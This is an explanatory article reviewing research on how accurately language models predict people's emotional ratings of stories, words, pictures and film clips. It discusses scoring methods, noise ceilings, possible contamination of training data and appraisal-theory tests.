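# How accurately language models predict human feelings, and what their accuracy shows

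## What is predicted, and how accuracy is scored

People can ask a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, how a word, photograph, insult or loss will make someone feel. Since about 2023, psychologists and computer scientists have tested the models' predictions by asking people the same questions and comparing the two sets of numerical answers.

In one such test, a student has worked hard for a pre-med quiz but does not know half the answers, because her section leader forgot to assign several of the main readings. The section leader refuses to raise her grade. How sad is she, on a scale from 0 to 10? The story is one of 200 that Skerry and Saxe (2015) used in *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features* to study how people infer what others feel. Each story describes, in two or three sentences, a situation that should make a character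 feel one of 20 emotions. None of the stories mentions the character's reaction, so readers have to infer the feeling from the events. In *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*, Tak and Gratch (2024) gave the stories, and the questions people had answered about them, to GPT-4, arguably the most capable language model at the time. GPT-4's average sadness ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.942, where 1 is the maximum. The correlation was 0.970 for happiness but only 0.671 for surprise.

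Whether 0.942 is a good score depends partly on how a program produces a rating. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, based on its training on a very large body of writing. To answer a question, it draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats, as *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) explains. To get a rating, researchers usually give the model the question that human raters saw and ask it to answer with only a number. The next token is then nearly always a number. But any token with a probability above zero can be drawn, so occasionally the answer begins "As an AI model I cannot" and there is no rating to score.

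The temperature setting controls how random the model's answers are. Tak and Gratch set it to 0, where the model almost always gives its most likely answer, and asked each question eight times. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, set it to 1 and ran 20 complete passes through their lists of words and pictures, treating each pass as one participant. The passes differed from one another less than human raters did in every comparison. Other researchers don't use the written answer and instead average the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025), which collected ratings of metaphors, gives "Evolution is a lottery" as an example. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the rating 2 a probability of 0.768, the rating 3 a probability of 0.195 and the rating 1 a probability of 0.037,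 so the weighted rating is 2.158.

These methods do not always give the same result. *Don't Ask* (2026) compared several ways of reading the same 32,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. The most likely digit took only a few values, while the weighted rating spread out about as much as answers drawn at random from the model's probabilities. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), the correlation between written and weighted ratings ranged from 0.77 to 0.99, depending on the model and the question. Neither study concerned predictions of human feelings, but the same can happen there. Two teams could test one model on the same list of words and report somewhat different scores just because they used different methods.

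### Whose feeling, and when

An affective reaction is what a person feels in response to something. Researchers usually measure it by self-report, asking the person for a rating. Two common scales are valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and arousal, which is how activated or calm the person is. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories*, following the psychologist James Russell, places most emotions on these two scales, with anger as unpleasant and high in arousal, sadness as unpleasant and low in arousal, and calm as pleasant and low in arousal.

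The wording of a question matters because it determines whose feelings the answer describes. In *Implicit motives predict affective responses to emotional expressions*, participants looked at photographs of faces and rated on two 5-point scales how the pictures made them feel. Judging what the person in the photograph feels is a different task, and someone can do one well and the other badly. Questions given to models often don't make clear whose feelings they are about. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) uses an arousal question from a human study of English words, about how excited and jittery, rather than relaxed or sleepy, a word makes "you" feel. It isn't obvious who "you" refers to when the question is put to a model, so researchers treat the model's answer as a prediction of what people would say.

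What is predicted also depends on when people rate their feelings. In *Surprisingness and Occupational Engagement Influence Affective Forecasting in Career-Relevant Contexts*, participants rated beforehand how a video would make them feel, then how they felt in the ten minutes after it ended and, a week later, how they had felt. For the same person and video, these ratings give an anticipated feeling, a feeling reported roughly when it occurred, and a remembered feeling. A friend's guess about how the video affected that person would be a fourth quantity, the feeling attributed by an onlooker.

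People often rate a feeling differently in the moment than when they remember it later. In *Memorable meals*, participants rated their happiness while eating over eight days, and these ratings averaged 80.44. Their ratings from memory averaged 75.35 at the end of that period and 79.31 four weeks later. Most studies find that people instead remember their feelings as stronger than they reported at the time, according to *A Review of Explicit and Implicit Assumptions When Providing Personalized Feedback*. Researchers call a difference in either direction the memory-experience gap. *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions* cites an explanation by the psychologists Robinson and Clore that people draw on different sources of knowledge when they report how they feel now, how they felt today and how they felt last month. Because the direction of the gap varies between studies, there is no standard correction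 for converting remembered ratings into momentary ones.

Psychologists call the prediction of one's own future feelings affective forecasting. The term applies loosely to language models, which can forecast only other people's feelings. In *“Worse than I anticipated” or “This isn’t so bad”?*, people said how they expected to feel during activities in their schedule and then reported how they had felt. Their forecasts of positive feeling in general were within half a point of the later report 62% of the time, but their forecasts of happiness were that close only 45% of the time.

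A felt rating comes from the person who had the feeling, and an attributed rating comes from an onlooker. Empathic accuracy is how closely the onlooker's estimate matches the person's own report. The student with the quiz is fictional, so there is no felt rating of her sadness. The people who rated it were onlookers, as was GPT-4. The correlation of 0.942 therefore measures how well GPT-4 reproduced readers' guesses.

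Other tests look similar but have different targets. Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Affect Analysis*, asked models how strongly a picture would elicit an emotion in an average person, and compared the answers with average ratings from people who had viewed the pictures. Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *The signal is the ceiling*, had a model use each baseball fan's written comments to predict that fan's rating of the game from 0 to 10.

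### Correlation and absolute error

The Pearson correlation, written *r*, is the score that most of these studies report. For two lists of ratings *x* and *y* it is

r = cov(x, y) / (s_x · s_y)

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two lists rise and fall together, and each *s* is a standard deviation, a measure of how widely one list spreads around its own average. It runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. The formula subtracts each list's own average and divides by each list's own spread, and so *r* takes no notice of a model that rates everything too high or stretches the scale. Suppose people's average sadness ratings for three stories are 2, 4 and 6, and a model answers 5, 7 and 9. The correlation is a perfect 1. The model is also wrong by three points every time.

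Absolute error is the distance between the prediction and the human rating, in scale points, averaged over items. Nowicki and colleagues report both correlation and absolute error, and their results for joy show that models with the same correlation can have very different errors. On a library of 480 AI-generated pictures rated on 7-point scales, five models each had a correlation of 0.95 with people's joy ratings. Their average errors ranged from 0.66 points for Gemini 3 Flash, through 1.16 for GPT-4.1, to 1.46 for the small open model InternVL 3.5 8B. Gemma 3 27B had a slightly lower correlation (0.93) but a smaller error (0.75) than four of those five. The models ordered the pictures well but usually overestimated how strongly people would respond.

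Two models can also have similar errors but very different correlations. For anger ratings on a library of photographs, GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.49 points and a correlation of 0.78, while the small model Qwen 2.5 7B had an error of 0.48 points and a correlation of 0.43. Photographs rarely make people clearly angry, so most of the human ratings are probably near the bottom of the scale. A model can stay close to them by predicting low anger for every picture, even if it is poor at predicting which pictures make people angrier.

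Prediction errors should be read against the width of the rating scale. The average error across models was 0.93 on the 7-point scales and 1.29 on a 9-point scale, but both are about 16% of the scale's width. The spread of the answers also matters. In the baseball study, GPT-4.1 came within one point of the fan's own rating 67% to 69% of the time, depending on the prompt. But roughly half the fans had given a 9 or a 10, so a program that always answered 9 would have come within a point for at least half of them. The study's three researchers work at Dimension Labs, whose platform ran the test. Absolute error also doesn't show whether predictions were too high or too low, which can be the most informative part. In an earlier paper, the same team found that 86% of the large errors on these surveys were too low, mostly where fans had complained about parking or queues but still enjoyed themselves.

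### Agreement scores

Some tests offer a choice of answers instead of a scale. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) put questions about short stories to 567 people and three models, and counted how often each model gave the answer most people gave. Random guessing would score 25% with four options and 50% with two, so the percentage is hard to interpret alone. For comparison, the study also measured how often each participant agreed with the majority of the other participants. On one set of questions, which asked which of four emotions a character felt, people matched the majority 64% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62%.

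On other questions the models beat people. When the task was to infer what had happened from a character's feelings and thoughts, Claude matched the majority answer 89% of the time in one set of stories, while people matched it 76% of the time. But a model can beat people this way without understanding anyone better than a typical person does, because the score measures agreement with the majority. If 76% of people chose the popular answer on every question, the average person would score 76%, and a program that always chose the popular answer would score 100%.

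Krippendorff's alpha is a stricter measure of agreement, and it works for any number of raters and for categories as well as scales. Its formula is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement among the raters and D_e is the disagreement that chance would produce if someone shuffled the same ratings at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a numerical scale it counts a constant shift as disagreement, so the model that rated every story three points too sad would lose marks here that it keeps under Pearson's *r*.

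Tak and Gratch used alpha in a second test, on 1,200 accounts of events from people's own lives. Both the writer and outside readers had rated each event on several appraisals (evaluations of an event that, according to one theory, lead to emotions). For how pleasant the event was, GPT-4 reached an alpha of 0.911 with the average reader and 0.803 with the writer, while the readers reached 0.743 among themselves. GPT-4's higher agreement with the average reader may be due as much to the averaging as to GPT-4.

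### Averages, individuals and the noise ceiling

In a hypothetical example, people rate the sadness of many stories. A story's true mean is the average rating it would get from an unlimited number of people. Across stories, the true means have a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 1. Each person's rating differs from the true mean by an individual deviation. These deviations have a variance of 3 and are unrelated to the true means or to other people's deviations. A predictor gives every story's true mean exactly.

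Suppose a predictor gives the true mean rating of every item exactly, the true means have a variance of 1, and each person's deviations from them have a variance of 3. One person's ratings then have a variance of 1 + 3 = 4. The predictor accounts for 1 of the 4, so its correlation with that person's ratings is the square root of 1/4, which is 0.50. Averaging the ratings of 30 people leaves the true means unchanged but divides the variance of the deviations by 30, from 3 to 0.1. The total variance is then 1.1, so the same predictions have a correlation with the average ratings of the square root of 1/1.1, about 0.95. With ten people, the correlation would be about 0.88. The absolute error also falls. If the deviations follow a bell curve, the predictor misses the single person's ratings by about 1.4 points on average and the 30-person mean by about 0.25.

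Correlations of 0.50 and 0.95 can reflect the same predictive skill, so a score means little unless we know whose ratings the model was predicting. Each picture in Nowicki and colleagues' test had between 39 and 70 raters, and using that many raters pushes the correlation well toward the high end for a given level of skill.

The noise ceiling is the highest score any predictor could reach, given how inconsistent the human ratings are. In the example, it is 0.95 for the average of 30 people. For one person, it is 0.50 if the predictor knows only the story. A predictor that also knew about the person could score higher, because some differences between people are stable. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) used data from about 2,000 people who answered the same survey questions twice, typically four weeks apart, and found that 61% of the variance in individual deviations persisted.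 If the same share held for the sadness ratings, a predictor that knew each rater thoroughly could reach about 0.84 for a single person.

Language models predict average responses much better than they predict how individuals differ from the average. Ahn and colleagues tested models that were given some description of each person, using four datasets made up mostly of survey answers and psychology experiments. The models' predictions tracked the averages well, with a correlation of 0.774 in one dataset, but explained only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variance in individuals' deviations from them. In all four datasets, predicting the human average for everyone was more accurate than using the models. The datasets did not consist of ratings of emotional pictures or stories, so the exact figures may not apply to those. Of 52 studies that had used such predictions, 35 had checked them only against averages.

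Nobody knows the true means, so researchers estimate the ceiling from how well the raters agree with each other. They often split the raters randomly into two halves and correlate the halves' average ratings. Nowicki and colleagues report that the halves correlate at 0.87 or more for valence and for most single emotions, but at only 0.69 for arousal on the AI-generated pictures. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model overall, reached 0.39 on that arousal task, which they report as 56% of the human ceiling.

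That percentage is probably too high, because the averages of the two halves are both noisy, whereas a perfect predictor has no noise of its own. In the worked example, two halves of 15 people would correlate at 0.83, while the perfect predictor reaches 0.95 with all 30. A model can therefore score above a split-half figure. If the 0.69 is the plain correlation between halves, as the paper's wording suggests, a perfect predictor of arousal could reach about 0.90, and 0.39 is less than half of that.

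A ceiling on accuracy also depends on who gave the ratings, the instructions they followed and the list of emotions they chose from. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) warns against treating such a ceiling as a claim about any individual's "true emotion".

There are two possible explanations for a model scoring close to its ceiling. One is experiential knowledge, meaning that the model has something like the knowledge of what a feeling is like that people ordinarily gain by having it. The other is description fluency, meaning that the model has learned from text how to produce what people say about feelings.

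## Average emotional ratings of words, pictures and films

Most of the high scores come from tests on standard sets of words and pictures. Psychologists use these sets to provoke feelings in experiments when they need to know beforehand what people usually feel. Each set comes with affective norms, a published table of the average rating for every item. Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW), from 1999, covers words. The International Affective Picture System (IAPS), the Nencki Affective Picture System (NAPS) and the Open Affective Standardized Image Set (OASIS) cover pictures. For NAPS, 204 people, most of them European, each rated 362 of the 1,356 pictures, which gave about 55 ratings per picture (Romeo and Testolin, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Can Emulate Human Normative Judgments on Emotional Visual Scenes*).

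Researchers can test a model by correlating its ratings with the averages in the table, without recruiting any new participants.

In 2025, Ogg and colleagues compared people's emotional ratings with those of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three small open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Solar 10.7B). On the ANEW words, GPT-4o's ratings, averaged over 20 runs, correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93 for happiness, sadness, anger, fear and disgust, and at 0.90 for valence, but only 0.79 for arousal. On the OASIS pictures, the correlations were 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal.

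Newer models have not clearly improved on this. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on OASIS, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna Pro. The median correlation for valence was 0.891, and the highest was 0.923, from Claude Opus 5. No model exceeded 0.709 for arousal, which is lower than GPT-4o's result on the same pictures. The newer models may not be worse, though, because the methods differed. Ogg and colleagues averaged 20 answers and told the models to use the full range of the scale, while Ridoy and colleagues took a single answer at temperature 0.

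Nowicki and colleagues benchmarked 16 vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. All 16 had to name the emotion that people had rated highest for each picture, and seven also predicted the ratings. Their predictions correlated with people's ratings at an average of 0.71 on IAPS, 0.76 on NAPS and 0.82 on a library of AI-generated pictures. Gemini 3 Flash did best on all three, with 0.80, 0.88 and 0.84. Anger was much harder to name. It was the top-rated emotion for only seven of the 504 NAPS pictures, and Gemini 3 Flash identified none of them.

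### Films and brain responses

*GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels* (Suominen, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Turku, tested GPT-4.1 on films. A journal has conditionally accepted an article on the same data. A total of 519 people rated short clips, mainly from Hollywood films, on 48 scales covering emotions such as disgust and awe and broader dimensions such as valence. One set had 234 clips and the other had 120, and ten people rated each clip on each scale. GPT-4.1 could not process video, so Suominen gave it eight still frames from each clip and a transcript of any speech. Suominen asked it the same question as the participants, how much the clip "makes you feel" each emotion, and averaged ten answers.

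Across all clips and scales, GPT-4.1's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.71 for the first set and 0.77 for the second. For 300 NAPS pictures, rated on eight scales and compared with existing norms, the correlation was 0.80. Correlations for single emotions in the first set ranged from 0.20 for entrancement to 0.88 for empathic pain, with a median of 0.65. The median in the second set was 0.79.

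One person's ratings typically correlated with the average of the others at 0.43 in the first set and 0.61 in the second, so GPT-4.1 was clearly more accurate than a typical individual. Suominen also compares it with groups of five people, whose averages correlated with each other at 0.62 and 0.79, and GPT-4.1 matched or slightly beat them. This comparison favours the model because its target was the average of ten people, which is less noisy than an average of five. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, which describes how averages become more reliable as raters are added, a new group of five would correlate with the ten-person averages at about 0.69 and 0.84, so GPT-4.1 was about as accurate as the average of three or four people.

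The study also used brain scans of 97 people viewing clips from the first set and the 300 pictures. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. For each emotion, Suominen used the human ratings to predict when activity would rise and fall, then measured how closely each point in the brain followed that prediction. This produced a map for each emotion, such as fear, showing the brain regions associated with it. Suominen then made a second set of maps using GPT-4.1's ratings. The two sets correlated at 0.91 on average for the films and 0.97 for the pictures.

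This is useful to neuroscientists who want to avoid paying human raters, but it adds little evidence that GPT-4.1 shares the feelings. Both maps use brain data from the same 97 people and differ only in the ratings. A program that copied the human ratings from a spreadsheet would produce a perfect match without processing the films. The maps can also be similar when the ratings are not especially close. In the film set, the typical correlation for a single emotion was 0.65.

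*Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined how models organise emotions by repeatedly giving them three items from 2,180 emotional videos and asking for the odd one out. Qwen2-VL received the videos, while Llama 3.1 received written captions. From millions of choices, the researchers calculated 30 numbers for each video, so that videos a model treated as similar had similar numbers. Both models' choices grouped the videos into recognisable emotions such as amusement, fear and craving, although neither model had been given those labels for the task. Many of the 30 numbers combined an emotion category with a broader dimension.

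Du and colleagues then checked whether videos with similar numbers also produced similar brain activity in five people, using scans from Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues' *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed* (2020). Qwen2-VL's numbers matched the brain activity better than Llama's numbers or those derived from people's own emotion ratings. Du and colleagues conclude that rating scales misrepresent how the brain organises emotion, and that learning from images brings a model closer to that organisation.

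A simpler explanation for Qwen2-VL's advantage is that it processed the videos, so its choices could reflect what was on screen as well as how it would make people feel. Emotion ratings leave out much of what was on screen. The advantage was particularly evident in a group of brain regions that included high-level visual cortex, where information about the images would help. The comparison with people was also indirect, because Du and colleagues simulated people's choices in the odd-one-out task from older ratings instead of having people do the task. They attribute the models' abilities to regularities in human expression, not to experience.

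### Whether the norms were in the training data

The ANEW and OASIS ratings are public, so a model's training data could have included them, and the model could be repeating them. With such contamination, a high correlation would not show whether the model can predict reactions to anything new.

The Turku film ratings are the best evidence against memorisation as the explanation. Suominen's team collected them for the study and had not published them when GPT-4.1 was tested, so the model could not have memorised them. It may have learned from reviews or plot summaries of the films, but it would still have had to infer the ratings from those.

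The evidence from NAPS is less convincing. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the valence norms at 0.91, and Romeo and Testolin argue that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were extremely unlikely to have seen the pictures, because researchers have to request access. But copies of the pictures or their ratings could still have reached the internet.

In Nowicki and colleagues' benchmark, the average correlation was highest on the AI-generated pictures, whereas models that relied on memorised norms should do worse on new pictures. But these pictures are probably easier, because their creators designed them to evoke particular emotions and gave the human raters explicit definitions. The ratings are also public, so newer models could have trained on them.

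One result in the benchmark does fit contamination. When naming the top emotion, Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on the older picture sets, by 8 percentage points on NAPS and 2 on IAPS, but 9 points lower on the AI-generated pictures. Newer models may have memorised more of the ratings for the older sets. Nowicki and colleagues suggest instead that step-by-step reasoning helps with ambiguous pictures and leads models to second-guess obvious ones, but they did not test this explanation.

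The weak arousal scores are harder to reconcile with memorisation. The OASIS norms include valence and arousal, so a model that had memorised them should reproduce both. It would also reproduce the random error in the averages, so low agreement among the human raters would not lower its scores. Yet the 17 models in Ridoy and colleagues' study had a median correlation of 0.891 for valence and only 0.667 for arousal. Contamination may raise some scores on the older sets, but it probably doesn't explain most of the models' accuracy.

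### Disagreement behind the averages

An average of 4 on a 7-point scale could mean that everyone answered 4, or that half the raters answered 1 and half answered 7. Tests against rating norms usually use only the averages, so a model can score well without predicting whether the raters agreed.

Simulated participants don't reproduce the disagreement among people. The low variation among Ogg and colleagues' 20 runs is unsurprising, because the runs all use one model and the same question and differ only through random sampling, whereas people also differ in age, experience and taste. Romeo and Testolin also found less variation than among people when they asked three models about each picture ten times. The models' ratings often came with a statement that they were guesses at how people would typically react. Occasionally a model responded as an invented person instead, justifying a rating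 with "I am a vegetarian".

GPT-4o also made larger errors on pictures that people disagreed about. For single emotions, the correlation between its error and the spread of human ratings was 0.69. Some of this correlation may come from the many pictures that are easy to predict. If nearly everyone reports no anger at a landscape, the ratings have almost no spread and the model's error is likely to be small.

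Ridoy and colleagues tested whether models could predict how ratings differ between age groups. They asked each model to rate the OASIS pictures as a young, middle-aged or older adult, and compared the resulting differences with those in ratings from 822 people aged 18 to 74. Older people tended to give relatively higher ratings to pictures that were more pleasant overall, and a picture's average pleasantness correlated with the age difference at 0.897. The models' predicted age differences correlated with the real ones at between −0.106 and 0.196. After the researchers removed the effect of pleasantness, the highest correlation was 0.093, against an estimated ceiling of 0.595.

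On 54 pleasant pictures marked as sensitive, the models got the direction of the age difference wrong. Their ratings averaged 0.845 points lower when they answered as an older adult than as a young one, while older people's real ratings averaged 0.443 points higher than younger people's. Only 41 participants were 60 or older, so the size of the human difference is uncertain. But the match between the models' and people's age differences across all the pictures remained weak under ten ways of estimating the age effect.

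Giving models more information about the raters doesn't reliably improve their predictions. When Nowicki and colleagues gave two models each rater's age, gender and country, the predictions generally became less accurate. Adding the rater's emotional state improved predictions of arousal but had inconsistent effects on other predictions. The averages can still be useful, for example to a researcher choosing unpleasant pictures for an experiment, who may need only the average reaction.

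### Reading valence from content

A model may not need to predict feelings to score well on valence. Most people know that a photograph of an injured animal is unpleasant, whether or not it upsets them. The NAPS valence question asked people how they were "judging" the picture, from very negative to very positive, while the arousal question asked how they were feeling. Romeo and Testolin suggest that models may mainly analyse what a picture means rather than its emotional effect.

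*Evaluating the capacity of large language models to interpret emotions in images* (Alrasheed, Alghihab and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on the 730 pictures of the Geneva Affective Picture Database (GAPED). The positive pictures show babies, young animals and nature, and the negative ones show snakes, spiders, cruelty to animals and human rights violations. People's average valence ratings, from 0 to 100, were 89.6 for the positive pictures and 21.3 for those of animal cruelty, so a program that could only recognise these categories would rank many of the pictures correctly by valence. In a second test, GPT-4 described each picture and then rated the description alone. These ratings were only slightly less accurate, although the descriptions may have included emotional language.

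Valence was easier to predict than arousal in every test below. Romeo and Testolin's figures are rank correlations, which compare only the order of the ratings.

| Study | Model | Items | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ogg and colleagues | GPT-4o | ANEW words | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Ogg and colleagues | GPT-4o | OASIS pictures | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Romeo and Testolin | GPT-4o | NAPS pictures | 0.91 | 0.77 |
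| Alrasheed and colleagues | GPT-4 | GAPED pictures | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Nowicki and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | NAPS pictures | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Nowicki and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | IAPS pictures | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Ridoy and colleagues | 17 models (median) | OASIS pictures | 0.89 | 0.67 |

People also agree less about arousal, but this doesn't explain the whole gap. Two halves of the IAPS raters would agree on arousal at an estimated 0.85, far above Gemini 3 Flash's 0.58.

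Good predictions of individual emotions are some evidence that models do more than separate pleasant from unpleasant. On IAPS, Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.84 for anger, 0.86 for disgust and 0.88 for fear. But ratings of different emotions overlap. In the Turku study, the 48 scales fell mostly into a pleasant group and an unpleasant group, so a model that predicted only pleasantness would partly predict many of them.

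Surprise is a harder test because it can be pleasant or unpleasant. The seven models' correlations for surprise averaged only 0.39 on IAPS and 0.54 on NAPS. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.59 and 0.82, so newer models may be improving at more than valence. Nowicki and colleagues point out that surprise depends on what the viewer expected, and that anger often depends on a judgement about someone's behaviour. A single photograph often gives little information about either.

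## Appraisal: inferring an emotion from a situation

A story can include details that a photograph usually leaves out, such as what a person wanted, what she expected and whom she blames. According to appraisal theory, a family of psychological theories, emotions come from how a person evaluates an event in these respects, not from the event alone. Each such evaluation is called an appraisal.

The following example extends one from Gandhi and colleagues about Amy, a high-school student applying to college. A state college rejects Amy and a private college accepts her. If she wanted the state college and thinks admissions are mostly random, she will probably be disappointed. If she wanted it and thinks the decision was largely under her control, she is more likely to be frustrated. If she wanted the private college but expected it to reject her, she may be relieved. The outcome is the same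 in all three cases, but her emotion depends on her goal, her sense of control and her expectations.

Versions of the theory differ in which appraisals they include. *Am I Winning or Losing?* notes that in several versions, the most central appraisal is whether the event helps or obstructs the person's goal. The psychologist Klaus Scherer's version, which *Levels of Valence* outlines, adds many others, including how new the event is, what caused it, whether the person can cope with it and whether it meets her own and other people's standards. The combination of appraisals is supposed to determine which emotion the person feels and how strongly.

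A language model could name Amy's emotion without working any of this out. Rejection and disappointment often appear together in writing, so the model could learn to answer "disappointed" whenever a story mentions a rejection. That answer would be right for the first Amy but wrong for the third. To get all three right, a model has to use the story's details about her goal, control and expectations. Researchers therefore ask models for the appraisals as well as the emotion, or change an appraisal and check whether the predicted emotion changes too.

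Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings*, had GPT-4 rate 21 appraisals of events from written descriptions. GPT-4 already did about as well as human readers or slightly better, and it improved when the researchers took the majority answer from five attempts. Longer descriptions made both GPT-4 and the readers more accurate.

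### Inferring in several directions

Gandhi and colleagues built their 2024 test from a causal template in which an outcome and two appraisals together cause an emotion. A language model filled in the template for each background story by writing two possible outcomes and two versions of each appraisal. In a story about Amy applying to college, one appraisal is whether she wants to attend the state college or the private one. The other is whether she thinks she can influence the decision or thinks it is mostly random.

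Each story had two possible outcomes and two versions of each of its two appraisals, which made eight scenarios. For each scenario, the researchers hid either the emotion, the outcome or one of the appraisals, and asked people and models to infer it from the other three. This gave 32 questions per story. Ten stories were about goals and control, and ten were about safety and expectedness. Every question was asked once with text alone and once with a picture of the character's facial expression, for a total of 1,280 questions. Each question got about 20 answers from people. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

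Questions that give a person's emotion and ask what led to it are harder to answer by associating words. In one example, the state college accepted Amy, the private one rejected her, she thought she could influence the decision, and she was joyful. The question is which college she wanted. If only her emotion is changed, from joy to disappointment, the answer changes from the state college to the private one.

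The table shows how often people and models gave the majority answer on some of the text-only questions.

| Stories about | What was hidden | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and control | Outcome | 92% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 87% |
| Goals and control | The character's goal | 86% | GPT-4 Turbo, 89% |
| Goals and control | The character's sense of control | 73% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 87% |
| Safety and expectedness | Outcome | 76% | GPT-4 Turbo, 90% |
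| Safety and expectedness | Whether the character felt safe | 70% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 61% |

This score favours any program that reliably picks the popular answer, so the cases where models beat people are not very informative. The safety result is more informative, because Claude did worse than the average participant despite that advantage. Whether an outcome was safe depended on how the character saw it, and the models generally did worse on safety than on goals or control.

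Telling models to reason step by step before answering raised their agreement with the majority by 6.9 percentage points on average, and raised GPT-4 Turbo's score for inferring goals from 71% to 89%. Pictures of facial expressions made emotions easier to infer but sometimes lowered scores on other questions. For example, Claude's score for inferring outcomes in the goal and control stories fell from 87% to 73% when it also had the picture.

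The researchers had originally given each scenario an emotion label based on appraisal theory, but these labels predicted people's answers poorly. In the stories about safety and expectedness, the label matched participants' answers only 41% of the time, while participants agreed with the majority of the other participants 69% of the time. The labels may have been badly chosen. The researchers labeled characters "relieved" if they were safe and had expected the outcome, and "surprised" if they were safe but had not expected it. Many people would probably say that relief comes when something bad they expected doesn't happen.

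Gandhi and colleagues responded by scoring the models against the majority answer instead of the theory. In other tests, the answer key comes from a theory or from whoever wrote the stories. On those tests, a model could beat people by following the theory more closely than they do, even if it predicts people's own judgements no better.

### Recovering the intended emotion

Tak and Gratch's first study, from 2024, used this kind of answer key, which listed which of 20 emotions each of Skerry and Saxe's stories was meant to evoke. GPT-4 rated the stories on those emotions and on 38 appraisals.

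Many of the appraisals overlapped, so Tak and Gratch selected ten for most of their analysis. GPT-4's average ratings of the situation's pleasantness correlated with people's at 0.945, and its ratings of whether the situation affected the character's self-esteem correlated at 0.912. The lowest correlation was 0.528, for whether the character's emotion was about something that had already happened. People disagreed considerably on that question.

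Tak and Gratch then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort items into categories, to predict from the ten appraisal ratings which emotion a story was meant to evoke. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The classifier was right 45.8% of the time with people's ratings and 94.5% of the time with GPT-4's. When it used all the appraisals instead of ten, its accuracy rose to 56.6% with people's ratings and 99.7% with GPT-4's. People who read the stories and chose the emotion themselves picked the intended one 65% of the time.

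GPT-4's ratings could be easier to classify than people's without GPT-4 understanding the stories any better. Consistent ratings are much easier for a classifier to sort, even when they contain no extra insight, and Tak and Gratch point out that GPT-4 is "essentially a single rater with some random noise", whereas the human ratings came from many people. They also suggest another explanation, that GPT-4 has learned an appraisal mechanism that makes finer distinctions.

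Suppose two equally common emotions differ on one appraisal, with average ratings of 4 and 6, and a classifier chooses between them by checking whether a rating is above or below 5. If the ratings for each emotion follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the classifier is right 69% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.5, it is right 98% of the time. The averages are the same in both cases, so the higher accuracy comes from more consistent ratings and doesn't reflect a better idea of how the emotions differ.

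GPT-4's repeated answers may have inflated its result further. Its eight sets of ratings for each story were probably nearly identical, because the temperature was 0. Tak and Gratch do not describe how they divided the ratings between training and testing. If sets for the same story ended up in both, the classifier could have matched the story by its ratings and output the correct emotion without learning anything general about that emotion. This would have worked less well with people's ratings, because different people rated the same story differently.

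Another analysis by Tak and Gratch suggests that GPT-4's advantage mostly disappears when people's ratings are averaged. They measured how much of the variance in each emotion rating the ten appraisals explained. They almost certainly used each story's average ratings, because the correlations are so high. The appraisals explained 77% of the variance in people's anger ratings and 59% in GPT-4's. For sadness, the figures were 86% for people and 81% for GPT-4. They were 73% and 76% for fear, and 51% and 55% for surprise.

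GPT-4 seemed to apply some rules more strictly than people do. Its surprise ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with how unexpected the event was, compared with 0.50 for people's ratings. It also attributed more surprise to the characters overall and used the ends of the appraisal scales more often. The stronger correlation may fit the textbook account better, but GPT-4 still agreed with people less on surprise than on any other emotion.

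### Emotions that are too distinct

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) examines this regularity, and its revised version includes models from 2026. The Pennsylvania State University researchers wrote 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions, with help from GPT-4o and several rounds of human checking. They asked 72 people in the United States and eight models to imagine being in the scenarios and rate 17 appraisals, such as how pleasant the situation was, from 1 to 11. The question named the emotion ("and you felt" guilt, for example), so the people and models appraised the same emotion.

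Each scenario's 17 ratings can be treated as a point in 17-dimensional space. An emotion is then a cloud of about 18 points, one for each of its scenarios. The researchers measured how spread out each cloud was and how far apart the clouds were. The models and people arranged the emotions in broadly similar ways, but all eight models' clouds were tighter and further apart than people's. This difference was largest for newer models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

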